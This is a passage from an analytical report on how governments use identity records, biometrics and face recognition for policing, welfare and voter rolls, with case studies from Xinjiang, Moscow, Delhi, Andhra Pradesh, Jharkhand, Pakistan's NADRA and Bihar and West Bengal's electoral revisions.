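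So far, public evidence suggests that AI is expanding what officials do more than it is replacing them. While its AI uses were multiplying, ICE was also planning a network of analysts, costing more than $100 million, to link field offices with national centres that process identity queries (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations*). Better searches produce more leads, and for now people still have to handle many of them. This evidence may be a poor guide to the next few years, because government contracts tend to lag behind the technology and AI agents are improving quickly. Some AI companies restrict surveillance uses of their models, but a government may be able to find a model without those limits.

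### Reasons for doubt

AI cannot correct a record without access to the right information. A more capable program that read only SAVE's outdated citizenship codes would make the same mistakes. It could help if it also had access to people's immigration files, or if it flagged that a man too poor to buy rice was unlikely to own a car, but officials would have to want such corrections.

Some governments may also care little about accuracy. In 2024, British police chiefs learned that their face-search system was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. They raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches yielding possible matches from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial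 recognition technology*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias. The Home Office says that officers review every match and that it has bought a replacement algorithm without significant bias. If police in a democracy put the number of leads ahead of their accuracy, police in a dictatorship may well do the same.

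Inaccurate surveillance can still frighten people, so a ruler who only wants to prevent protests may not need to identify every protester correctly. Bencherif argues that cameras suppress protest mainly because people know about them, and cites research that found cameras in several African cities clustered where opposition parties organise.

Accuracy still matters to rulers who want to stay in power. Punishing 100 innocent people for every organiser makes enemies of their families and gives everyone else less reason to obey, since obedience does not keep them safe. A government that can find the right 24,000 people can leave most of the population alone. More accurate AI could therefore make repression less visible and more effective.

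Citizens can use AI too. African civic groups use it to check facts, monitor hate speech and observe elections, but Bencherif points out that governments have far more data, computing power and technical staff. Barez and colleagues want researchers to build tools for ordinary people, such as phone software that scrambles faces in real time, though they accept that such tools could start an arms race.

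Auditors and courts may have more to gain from AI. A language model could read every entry in an identity agency's search log and pick out the officials who looked up journalists or former partners, a job that would take a human team years. The auditor would need access to the log. The National Physical Laboratory was able to test the British police software because the Home Office commissioned the work, whereas Amnesty International had to abandon its attempt to test the software behind Telangana's system.

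## Identity records in police systems: Xinjiang, Moscow and Delhi

Police in Xinjiang, Moscow and Delhi use cameras and software to look for people they consider a threat, but they search different records. Xinjiang's police link data on every resident to a national identity number. Moscow's police have compared camera images with photographs from passports, which nearly every Russian adult has. Delhi's police say they search only their own files on people with criminal records.

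### How Xinjiang's platform works

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in north-west China. In a crackdown that began in late 2016, the authorities put as many as a million people in "political education" camps. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers data on the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. The government presents such measures as a defence against terrorism, after attacks such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital.

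*China's Algorithms of Repression*, by Human Rights Watch, is the most detailed account of the platform. It analyses the phone app that officials use to send the platform data and receive orders. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The group had no password, so it could study the app's code, forms and menus but not the central system.

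Officials enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation, and the platform files them under the person's identity number. Since 2014 the authorities have sent about 200,000 officials to visit people's homes, where they collect some of this data. The platform also gathers data automatically from street cameras, some of which can recognise faces, and from sensors that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, machines called "data doors" collect these codes from people who probably think the police are checking only their faces or cards.

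The identity number lets the platform compare records from different places. At a petrol station, for example, a camera reads the number plate and the driver swipes an identity card. If the card does not belong to the car's registered owner, the platform sends an officer to find out why. The app contains similar alerts for people who:

- use a phone or identity card registered to someone else;
- use an unusual amount of electricity;
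- leave the area where they are registered to live, or stay abroad "for too long";
- have a phone, card or vehicle that the platform can no longer locate;
- are related to someone who has a new phone number or has gone missing.

The app also marks 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

If a household uses more electricity than usual, the platform sends an officer the meter reading and the dates. The officer asks the residents why and picks an answer from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or "no explanation". The officer then decides whether the police should investigate in depth.

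The response can be faster at a checkpoint. The app's code lists three actions for a person recognised there: collect information, hold them for questioning, or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, about a week after the police had released him from several weeks in detention. The police told him that they updated the list every day, and agreed that he had better stay at home.

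### Simple rules behind advanced sensors

Much of the platform appears to use "if a, then b" rules, like the one that compares a driver with a car's owner. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) similarly concludes that, although advanced computer vision collects the data, simple rules determined whom the authorities detained, according to investigators.

The evidence is stronger for the alerts than for the decision to send someone to a camp, because Human Rights Watch could not see how the central system ranked people or whether it also used statistical predictions. The app dates from November 2017, and the police may have added better software since. But the crackdown was already under way by that date, so mass detention did not require sophisticated AI. The police needed joined records and a government willing to detain people for lawful behaviour.

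Such crude rules must flag enormous numbers of harmless people. Xinjiang's authorities coped partly by using a great deal of labour and partly by caring little about mistakes. One official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The platform also helped to keep staff obedient by watching them. Its app scores officials on the tasks they complete and logs their location when they file a report. The crackdown also targeted officials whom the authorities thought disloyal. Human Rights Watch thought it unclear how long the authorities could keep up so much manual investigation, but AI agents might now remove that limit.

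Residents have no formal way to find out what the platform holds about them and no way to obtain redress. Chinese law contains some limits. For instance, it lets police search a phone only as part of a specific criminal investigation, and it does not make using WhatsApp a crime. These limits had little effect in Xinjiang because the police answer to the Communist Party and no independent court could enforce them.

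### Moscow's metro: fares, protests and the draft

Moscow's metro had about 5,000 working face-recognition cameras in 2020, according to The Moscow Times (2021). In February 2021 a metro spokesman promised that new cameras would not trace specific individuals. That same month, an unnamed law-enforcement official told the state news agency TASS that police had used face recognition to find and detain regular protesters before rallies for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

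Police were already using face recognition against protesters before the Moscow metro introduced face payment across its network in October 2021. The technology therefore probably did not simply spread from payments to policing, though paying by face may have made the cameras seem more ordinary. Sania and colleagues, however, describe Sfera, the metro's face-recognition system, as a payment system that the authorities later extended to political dissenters. Moscow's transport department has called it a "video analytics system", according to Dunya News' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, a Reuters investigation. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* describes a wider metro system used for both payments and security.

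The police can get face images from several sources. In some court cases against protesters that Reuters reviewed, officials had compared passport photographs with images from city cameras. According to Sania and colleagues, Sfera also uses data from public services and local administration. In at least one case, the picture apparently came from social media. The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes how a reporter named Ivanov was stopped as he entered the metro by police who did not know why the system had flagged him. His news outlet traced the picture to a post on its own Telegram channel.

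Moscow runs its video through four face-recognition algorithms and combines their results with a formula, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022). This may reduce false matches, though all four algorithms depend on the same image. Deciding whom to look for seems much simpler. OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests, found that police had put some people on a wanted list because of earlier protest charges. Police already had the names of these people, who had opposed the government openly, and did not have to predict who opposed it in secret.

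The police have used this in two ways. The first is to let a protest pass and detain people afterwards, which spares the government pictures of officers beating a crowd. According to OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, Moscow police made few arrests at a rally for Navalny on 21 April 2021, then detained participants over the following days. A court sentenced one student to ten days in detention.

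The other is to detain people before they can protest. On Russia Day, 12 June 2022, the system helped police detain at least 43 people in the metro. Some learned that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", and police later released several without further consequences, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). Police don't need a conviction if they only want to keep someone off the street for a day. OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one said they understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said that officials had mentioned Sfera.

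These numbers are small for a city of about 13 million, although OVD-Info can count only the cases it hears about. Even a short list of experienced protesters could matter more than a long one of ordinary citizens, because experienced protesters often know how to organise others.

When Russia began drafting men for the war in Ukraine in September 2022, police also used the metro's facial recognition system to look for draftees. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) describes a woman named Zhivtsova whom the system wrongly flagged as a draftee. She said the software had used a picture police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. The police let her go but charged her with "discrediting" the army because she had "no to war" tattooed on her palm.

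Courts have offered little protection. In 2020 a Moscow court rejected an opposition activist's lawsuit over the cameras, and a 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its restrictions. In the cases Reuters reviewed, about 90 percent of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed. Judges did drop some cases or return them to the police, often for procedural errors or lack of evidence, but this did not undo any time people had already spent in custody.

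### Delhi's cameras and the 2026 student protests

Delhi Police first bought face-recognition software to trace missing children. In 2018 they told the Delhi High Court that its accuracy was 2 percent, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*. The police later used it on protesters and suspects, and treated any similarity score above 80 percent as a match.

The camera network is now much larger. In February 2026 the home minister, Amit Shah, opened the latest phase of the Safe City Project. *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* (Niyogi, 2025) put the cost at about 7.98 billion rupees (roughly $90 million). The police said that 2,100 of the 10,000 AI cameras planned for the first phase were working at the launch, and that the network also included more than 15,000 older cameras. The software can detect faces,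 read number plates, recognise hand gestures and estimate crowd density, according to The News Minute's *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny*.

That summer, a group called the Cockroach Janata Party led protests at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, over a leaked medical entrance exam. Officers recorded the crowd with phones, camcorders and Meta smart glasses. Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, told the Delhi High Court that police had filmed protesters continuously from a tower, even as they ate and rested, and had threatened to send pictures to their parents. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta replied that police routinely record protests there to keep order, and called the petition "luxury litigation".

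In August the police told the Supreme Court that their software had matched 2,873 people at the site with existing records between 20 and 26 July. They denied watching everyone and said the searches covered only people with criminal records (Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*). An investigation team would pursue only those with records of serious offences such as murder or rape, and officers would first confirm each person's identity and presence, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'*. Menaka Guruswamy, a lawyer for one of the petitioners, objected in court that "they collect all pictures" (LiveLaw's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026)). Both accounts could be accurate, because software has to scan every face in a crowd to find the ones on a list.

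Some of the matches were wrong. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported in September that at least 25 of the people whom the software placed at the protest were in jail at the time. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary by a coaching site for civil-service candidates, reports that they were found in a check of only 205 of the 2,873 people. If so, at least 12 percent of those checked had been falsely matched.

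The true error rate could be much higher, because jail records expose a false match only when the person matched was in jail at the time. If a quarter of the people in the police files were in jail that week, and everyone in the files was equally likely to be falsely matched, about half of all matches would have to be wrong to produce this result. The rate for all 2,873 could also be lower, if the checkers chose people who were likely to be in jail. The promised field checks should clear anyone who was in jail, but they would be less help to an innocent person who was at home alone.

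### No sign of an Aadhaar search

There is no public evidence that Delhi Police searched Aadhaar photographs. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* reports that the police attributed all 2,873 matches to their own files, with 2,402 from a database called Crime Kundli and 471 from dossier records. Mehta also told the court that the people identified were in national crime-records data. An undisclosed search is still possible, especially since public accounts of the face database's size range from 20,000 known criminals to about 350,000 records.

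Which records police search matters most to people with no criminal history. Software that searches only police files cannot identify a student at their first protest, but a search of passport or Aadhaar photographs probably could. Limiting searches to police files offers less protection if police add protesters to those files. A 2019 *Indian Express* investigation found that Delhi Police had compiled a set of images of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" from protest footage.

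### What the Indian courts have done

The High Court did not rule on face recognition in Ghosh's case. On 28 July it suggested that she file a new petition after examining police procedures and the data protection law (Prasad, 2026, *Jantar Mantar Protests*). In a separate case, the same court has asked the government to respond to a challenge to a 2022 law on the biometrics that police and prisons can collect (Lokmat Times, *Delhi High Court issues notice on plea challenging biometric data law*).

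The main challenge moved to the Supreme Court, which agreed on 13 August to hear a petition from A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026) challenges the use of face recognition and related mass surveillance at the protest. Rahim wants the court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until parliament passes a law to regulate it, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). Delhi's system currently operates under a police order from June 2022, and the police carried out no privacy assessment before introducing it.

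The Supreme Court also told states not to take coercive action against protesters, except those with criminal antecedents, and ordered police to preserve their footage, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court clarifies student protest order exposing flawed policing of dissent* (2026). Civilsdaily reports that the court later quashed the criminal cases arising from the protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873. That exception gave the software's output considerable legal weight, because a false match could deprive someone of the protection other protesters received.

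*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) portrays a government that uses surveillance and AI to stamp out dissent. The government did not succeed in this case, and the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned on 25 July while cameras were still scanning the crowd.

### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues compared Xinjiang's platform and Sfera with four systems from countries with competitive elections. They gathered audits, procurement notices, leaked material and press investigations, mostly in July and August 2025. They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state.

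| System | Place | Use | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP | Xinjiang | Flagging people for police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognising faces in the metro | Expanding |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Tracking cars by number plate | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Expanding |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommending targets to Israel's military | Reportedly no longer in use |
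| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Dismantled |

Sania and colleagues looked for features that helped authorities coerce people, escape accountability or repress opponents in advance. Common ones included joining data from many sources, giving civil records to police, exempting security agencies from the law and relying too heavily on automated results. Some systems used ethnicity or nationality, directly or indirectly, to single people out. The researchers had expected these features to vary considerably between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern by type of regime.

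Human review often failed as a safeguard. Israel's military says analysts check Lavender's recommendations against international law, but press investigators found that analysts had spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male. American police have to record a reason when they search Flock's data, but many of the reasons they enter are too vague to audit.

Both centralised and scattered systems have escaped oversight. In Xinjiang and Moscow, a few officials control the system and almost nobody outside can veto what they do. Flock's cameras, by contrast, operate in more than 6,000 American cities, where local police, businesses and homeowners' associations use them under differing rules. Informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state restrictions, and Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. A city can cancel its contract, but that removes only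 its own cameras.

This finding complicates the case for decentralised identity systems, because separate databases offer little protection if many people can search them all. It counts less against Estonia's system, which lets citizens see who looked at their data.

Amsterdam's system, SlimmeCheck, was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. The city's welfare department built it to flag suspicious applications. In tests it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens or had a non-Western nationality. Officials ended the project after several bias audits, citing data that showed it performed worse than the existing method. Sania and colleagues conclude that governments should set minimum performance standards before a trial begins, so that officials can abandon a failing system without embarrassment. This seems sensible, though Amsterdam's task was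 easier than most because few people yet depended on the pilot.

Six cases cannot show how common these features are. Sania and colleagues chose surveillance, policing and similar systems that already had a public record, and they used mainly English-language sources. Controversial systems are better documented, so the sample probably overrepresents abuse. Without a comparison group of similar systems that caused little harm, it is hard to tell whether a feature such as data integration leads to repression or is just common in modern government. The sources also contained little information about design and testing, so safeguards that appear absent in Moscow or Xinjiang may exist but be secret.

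The larger gap is that Sania and colleagues left the study of features that restrain misuse, such as courts, auditors, newspapers and elections, to later work. These features are much of what separates a democracy from an autocracy. The study gives good reason to think that democracies build systems with many of the same weaknesses. Outcomes in Amsterdam and Xinjiang differed greatly, however, and the study cannot show how much the type of regime affects what happens after a system is built.

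## Withdrawing benefits, identity and the vote: India and Pakistan

A state can turn a record into a penalty by making a service or a right depend on it. The record may be a fingerprint match, a valid identity card or a name on the electoral roll. If someone's record is wrong, or an official changes it, everyone who checks it turns them away, and they then have to prove that the record is mistaken.

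Some people are excluded by error, as when a scanner could not read a labourer's worn fingerprints, or when Telangana's software wrongly recorded a rickshaw puller as the owner of another man's car. Others are excluded by a rule, such as a deadline to link two documents, even though nobody doubts who they are. Officials may also deliberately cut off a particular person or group. The refusal looks the same at the counter in all three cases. Better technology can reduce errors, but it cannot fix a harsh rule, and it could make deliberate targeting more precise.

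### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Biometric checks can also stop officials from stealing what the state owes to poor people. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports a randomised trial in eight districts of Andhra Pradesh with about 19 million rural residents. The state government introduced smartcards there for two schemes. One guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other pays small pensions, mainly to widows, elderly people and disabled people.

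Labourers used to travel to a post office for their wages. Many gave their passbooks to a local official, who withdrew the cash for them and had several ways to steal. If a labourer had earned 100 rupees, the official might report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60. He could also claim wages for people who had done no work, or who did not exist.

Under the new system, banks' contractors hired local people to pay out the money, preferably women who were not related to village officials. The labourer put a card into a device, which selected one of ten fingers at random and compared its print with a copy on the card. Anyone without a card could still collect the money by signing or thumb-printing a paper list.

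A lottery decided which sub-districts got the cards first. The 112 sub-districts chosen started more than two years before a control group of 45. The researchers surveyed households in both groups in 2010 and 2012, and compared what people received with what the government paid out in their names.

After two years, only about half of payments in the first group used smartcards, partly because some local officials tried to delay the project. The benefits were still large:

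- Households' earnings from the job scheme rose by 24 percent, while government spending on it did not change.
- The share of the scheme's money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, from roughly 31 percent to 18 percent.
- Labourers got their wages about six to ten days sooner and spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment.
- The share of households that found work on the scheme rose by 7 points from 42 percent, apparently because officials who could no longer invent work had to provide more of it.

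The reduction in theft from the job scheme was worth $38.5 million a year, more than nine times what the new system cost. About 90 percent of the people who had used the cards preferred them.

The fingerprint check explains only part of this. In villages that switched, wages arrived sooner for everyone, with or without a card, so the new way of delivering cash probably explains the faster payments. Theft fell only among people who had cards, which suggests that the fingerprint check reduced it. This last comparison is weaker than the rest of the study, because cards were not randomly assigned within villages.

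### Rations in Jharkhand

The same economists found much less favourable results in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies what happened when ration shops there began to require an Aadhaar fingerprint check before handing over subsidised grain. A lottery again decided the order in which 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, introduced the check.

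The new requirement did not reduce theft. It raised the average household's cost of collecting its grain by about 17 percent, mostly in time and wasted trips. Nearly a quarter of households had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and the value of the grain these households received fell by about 10 percent.

In mid-2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. It had previously sent a full supply every month, regardless of what was left from the month before. Now it subtracted the grain that the shopkeeper should still have had in stock. Many shopkeepers no longer had that grain, presumably because they had sold it on the open market, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Corruption fell, but Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations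 at some point during the reforms.

In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues complained that the researchers' public presentation of these findings gave the false impression that the experiment had shown authentication to reduce theft. They are right about the experiment, since its randomised part found no such effect. But the state could not have calculated the shopkeepers' missing stock without the machines' records, so authentication did help indirectly.

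Jharkhand also told officials in 2017 to cancel ration cards not linked to Aadhaar. That September, Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl, died in Simdega district, months after her family lost its card. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria. The family lost its card because of the linking rule, not because of a mistake about who they were, so even a perfect fingerprint reader would not have helped them.

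### Why the results differ

The two states had different kinds of theft. In Andhra Pradesh, officials claimed money in other people's names, which a fingerprint check makes much harder. In Jharkhand, shopkeepers mostly served real customers but gave them less grain than they recorded. A fingerprint check doesn't prevent this, because a shopkeeper can still give a verified customer four kilograms and record five.

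Andhra Pradesh also kept a manual option, so people could still get their wages if they lost a card or a device failed. This left room for theft, and the researchers had worried beforehand that it might cancel out the benefits. Jharkhand's shops were also supposed to have ways around a failed match, but these often did not work.

Perhaps the largest difference was what else the states changed when they introduced the technology. Andhra Pradesh brought the money closer to people's homes and put new staff in charge of it. In Jharkhand, people still dealt with the same shopkeeper at the same shop, but could now be turned away if a biometric check failed. The two studies suggest that a government should find out how officials are stealing before it chooses a remedy, and should deliver benefits manually when the remedy fails. They do not show that biometrics are good or bad in general.

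### Cooking gas from October 2026

India has since extended biometric checks to a subsidy that most of its households use. From 1 October 2026, households have needed an Aadhaar fingerprint or face check to buy cooking gas at the subsidised price, according to Prokerala's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). They need only one check, which a delivery worker can do on the doorstep with a phone app. Households that decline can still buy gas, but only at the market price and in smaller cylinders, if the local dealer has them. The subsidy was worth about 210 rupees (a little over $2) on a standard cylinder in September 2026.

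The petroleum ministry wants to remove duplicate connections and stop businesses from using gas meant for homes. Almost 90 percent of customers had completed the check by 19 September, after three years of text messages, visits and enrolment camps. The official figure of 274 million could be either the number who had done so or, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) reports, the total number of customers. Either way, between 28 and 31 million connections stood to lose the subsidy within two weeks. Some of these were probably duplicates, but others must have belonged to people who were ill, away from home or unaware of the deadline.

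The rule is fairly mild compared with what happened in Jharkhand, since nobody loses their supply, but the policy has become stricter. According to India Education Diary's *MoPNG issues clarification on Biometric Aadhaar Authentication of LPG Consumers*, the ministry had earlier assured customers that it had not stopped any service or benefit for people who had yet to authenticate. In March 2026, Moneylife's *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* argued that war in West Asia and the resulting gas shortage had given the government a new justification for a requirement it had long wanted. Burt's *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (2026) questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains. A well-off household can ignore a surcharge of 210 rupees, so in practice the system is most compulsory for the poor.

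### How NADRA blocks a card

In Pakistan the state can suspend a person's identity and so cut off every service that depends on it. NADRA staff change the card's status in the central register, and later checks fail even though the holder still has the card and it looks the same. In one case before the Sindh High Court, lawyers for the authorities said NADRA had "digitally impounded" a card on information from the ISI, the military's main intelligence agency. The ISI had placed the holder in a "confirmed alien family". NADRA's family tree makes it easy to extend that label to relatives.

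The holder of a blocked card cannot get a new SIM card, open a bank account, obtain a passport or vote, and a bank may freeze an existing account. A petitioner in a second case at the Sindh High Court complained that the block had stopped all his activities, including his daily business. Dawn reported that families who protested in Lahore had trouble enrolling their children in school.

The legal basis is Section 18 of the ordinance that created NADRA. It lets the authority cancel, impound or confiscate a card, mainly for fraud such as holding two cards or posing as a citizen, but the authority must notify the holder first. In the second Sindh case, however, the authority's lawyers argued that the law let it block cards on suspicion alone.

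Judges also order identity cards blocked, often to put pressure on people who owe money or have failed to appear in court. The Lahore High Court has rejected the use of blocks to enforce judgments, according to Digital Pakistan. It held that a card is a state document rather than property a court can seize, and that only NADRA may suspend one, on grounds set out in law.

Other institutions can have much the same effect. In January 2026 Noor Alam Khan, an opposition member of parliament, protested in the National Assembly about the loss of his identity card. ARY News' *JUI MNA says NADRA cancels his NIC* (2026) attributes the cancellation to NADRA in its headline, but quotes Khan as denying that NADRA had blocked the card. Khan complained that a state gas company had written a letter and the central bank had then "shutdown every thing".

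### Whose cards NADRA has blocked

Pakistan has a real problem with false identities. When an American drone killed Mullah Akhtar Mansour, the leader of the Afghan Taliban, in May 2016, he was carrying a Pakistani identity card in another name. NADRA then re-verified the whole population's records. *Ethnic bias seen in blocked CNICs* (Tanoli, 2017) reports that NADRA had blocked 344,597 cards by March 2017, mainly because it classed the holders as suspected or confirmed foreigners or was still checking them.

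About 63 percent of the blocked cards belonged to Pashto speakers, who made up about 18 percent of Pakistan's population. Some disparity was likely even with fair checks, because many Afghan refugees are Pashtuns and an Afghan who wanted a false identity would often pose as a Pakistani Pashtun. But the checks do not seem to have been fair. Shehryar Afridi, a minister in the next government, told parliament that officials had demanded records from before 1979 from Pashtuns and had blocked people whose faces looked Afghan (The News' *Govt cleared 181,000 CNICs of Pashtuns after coming into power*). Presumably staff rather than software judged the faces. Afridi also announced that his government had cleared 181,000 Pashtuns' cards, which suggests that a large share of the original blocks had little basis. However, he had an interest in making his predecessors look bad, and Usman Mobin, NADRA's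 chairman at the time, denied that prejudice played any part.

Blocking continued on a smaller scale. The interior ministry told the Senate in February 2026 that the authorities had impounded 195,110 cards in three years, of which 148,694 remained impounded (The News' *Senate told...: 195,110 CNICs impounded in 3 years, 46,416 revoked* (2026)). The difference of 46,416 equals the number of "revoked" cards in the reply, so these were probably blocks that officials had lifted. Dunya News gives the figures by area, which can be compared with the 2023 census:

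| Area | Cards blocked, 2023–2025 | Blocks per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Islamabad | 5,731 | 242 |
| Balochistan | 34,990 | 235 |
| Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 72,703 | 178 |
| Sindh | 49,666 | 89 |
| Punjab | 29,852 | 23 |

Ministers and newspapers drew attention to Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the mainly Pashtun province with the most blocks. Balochistan had more blocks relative to its population, at about ten times Punjab's rate. Both provinces border Afghanistan and have insurgencies, so the figures are consistent with a real search for impostors, collective suspicion of minorities, or both.

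Two months later the ministry gave the National Assembly a much lower total of 85,342 impounded cards, 37,258 of them by court order, according to The News' *Over 85,000 CNICs impounded in 3 years* (2026). The second reply listed cancelled, blocked and under-inquiry cards separately, which may explain the gap. On either count, the blocks affect fewer than one in 1,000 registered citizens. The ministry classified the cards by place and legal basis, so neither total shows how many belonged to political activists.

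The grounds for blocking a card can be weak. Arshad Khan, a tea seller who became famous through a photograph in 2016, got his card back in October 2025 after a NADRA board confirmed that he and his family were Pakistani (Aaj News' *LHC orders restoration of Arshad Chaiwala’s CNIC, NADRA confirms citizenship* (2025)). In July 2026 the Peshawar High Court stopped the deportation of a businessman named Quaid-i-Azam until NADRA had verified his citizenship (Aaj News' *PHC halts deportation of man named Quaid-i-Azam over blocked CNIC* (2026)).

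### The Hamdullah ruling and the rules in 2026

The clearest sign of political use is the case of Hafiz Hamdullah, a former senator from the religious party JUI-F and a critic of Imran Khan's government. NADRA declared him an "alien" in October 2019, according to Dawn's *IHC orders Nadra to restore Hafiz Hamdullah's CNIC* (2021), when his party was about to lead a march on Islamabad to demand Khan's resignation. The broadcasting regulator then told television channels not to invite him because he was no longer a citizen. The timing is suspicious, and the decision silenced an opponent. But the authorities had relied on an intelligence report, and the same court case involved less prominent people, so NADRA may have been following an existing practice that happened to affect a politician at a time that suited the government.

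The Islamabad High Court ruled in his favour in May 2021. In *Hafiz Hamdullah Saboor Versus Government of Pakistan* (2021), Chief Justice Athar Minallah held that someone born in Pakistan is a citizen by law, and that NADRA's job is to register citizens, not to decide who is one. NADRA had no power to block a card, because doing so would be "tantamount to suspending the citizenship" of its holder (Bashir, 2021, *NADRA can't block, cancel CNICs*). The court said that NADRA could not make someone stateless on the basis of an intelligence report, and told it to restore the cards in all 11 petitions (Dawn, *Nadra doesn't have powers to render a citizen stateless*). The court also struck down the television ban (Digital Rights Monitor, 2021, *PEMRA Notification Banning Former Senator from Appearing on TV*).

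The ruling helped the petitioners, but the ministry's later figures show that the practice continued. An Islamabad judgment does not bind the provincial high courts, and NADRA could still rely on Section 18. People continue to sue case by case. In May 2026, for example, two men asked the Sindh High Court to unblock cards that the authorities had blocked in connection with a police case. According to Justice Memon's order, NADRA's lawyer proposed that the men go to a NADRA office to complete the process under a Supreme Court judgment on the subject.

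The government has meanwhile sought clearer powers. In March 2026 a Senate committee passed a government bill that would let NADRA provisionally impound the cards of criminals and some suspects (Digital Rights Monitor's *New bill to give NADRA powers to block CNICs* (2026)). People would lose the use of their cards before they could contest the decision, which reverses the usual order. The bill suggests that ministers were not confident that existing law allowed such blocks.

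There is no public sign that AI selects the people NADRA blocks. The known reasons for blocking are intelligence reports, police cases, court orders and doubts about family documents. An agency that kept its reasons secret could add a predictive score to them without outsiders noticing.

### India's Special Intensive Revision

India's argument about proof of identity has moved from rations to voting. In June 2025 the Election Commission ordered a Special Intensive Revision of the electoral roll in Bihar, a state of about 130 million people. Officials asked all 78.9 million registered voters to submit a new form within a month, rather than correcting the existing roll. Voters on the 2003 roll could rely on that entry. Others had to supply one of 11 documents, such as a passport, a birth certificate or a school-leaving certificate, and younger voters also needed evidence about their parents.

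Aadhaar was not on the list, although India has spent more than 15 years persuading everyone to get it and it is the document that poor Indians are most likely to have. The Commission had a sound legal reason for leaving it out, because under the Aadhaar Act the number is not proof of citizenship, and foreigners who live in India can get one too. The petitioners who challenged the revision replied that several of the accepted documents did not prove citizenship either. In September 2025 the Supreme Court told the Commission to accept Aadhaar as a twelfth document, but only as proof of identity, not of entitlement to vote.

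### Deletions in Bihar

Officials left about 6.5 million names off the draft roll in August 2025, classifying those people as dead, moved, missing or registered twice. They then removed about 370,000 more names and added about 2.15 million, including new voters. The final roll was 4.7 million names shorter than the old one.

Many of these deletions were surely correct, since people die and move, and officials had not done a revision this thorough for over 20 years. In *Yes SIR, no voters*, a critical column, Anand accepts that the roll needed updating but points to a religious disparity. Muslims are about 17 percent of Bihar's population, but they made up 24.7 percent of the first, larger group removed and 32 percent of the 323,000 voters whom officials removed later. The deletion rate was 7.7 percent in Seemanchal, a north-eastern region with many Muslims.

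Anand says officials merely flagged the first group and "permanently deleted" the second, but most of the first group must also have been removed, or the roll could not have shrunk by 4.7 million. He calls Seemanchal's rate nearly double the state average, although the statewide loss, 4.7 million out of 78.9 million, is 6 percent. Electoral rolls do not list religion, so the analysts presumably inferred it from names. Migration could explain part of the gap, because officials making home visits can easily miss people who work in other states. Still, the rise from 24.7 to 32 percent is troubling, because the later removals involved individual decisions about people already on the draft roll. Anand complains that the Supreme Court never required the Commission to explain the rise.

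### "Logical discrepancies" in West Bengal

In November 2025 the Commission extended the revision to 12 more states and territories with about 510 million voters. West Bengal's draft roll, published in December, left out about 5.8 million people. The Commission's software then flagged around 12.5 million of the 70.8 million who remained, or more than one in six, for what it called "logical discrepancies". It compared each voter's details with the 2002 roll and with those of relatives, and raised an alert if:

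- the father's name did not match;
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 50 years older than the voter;
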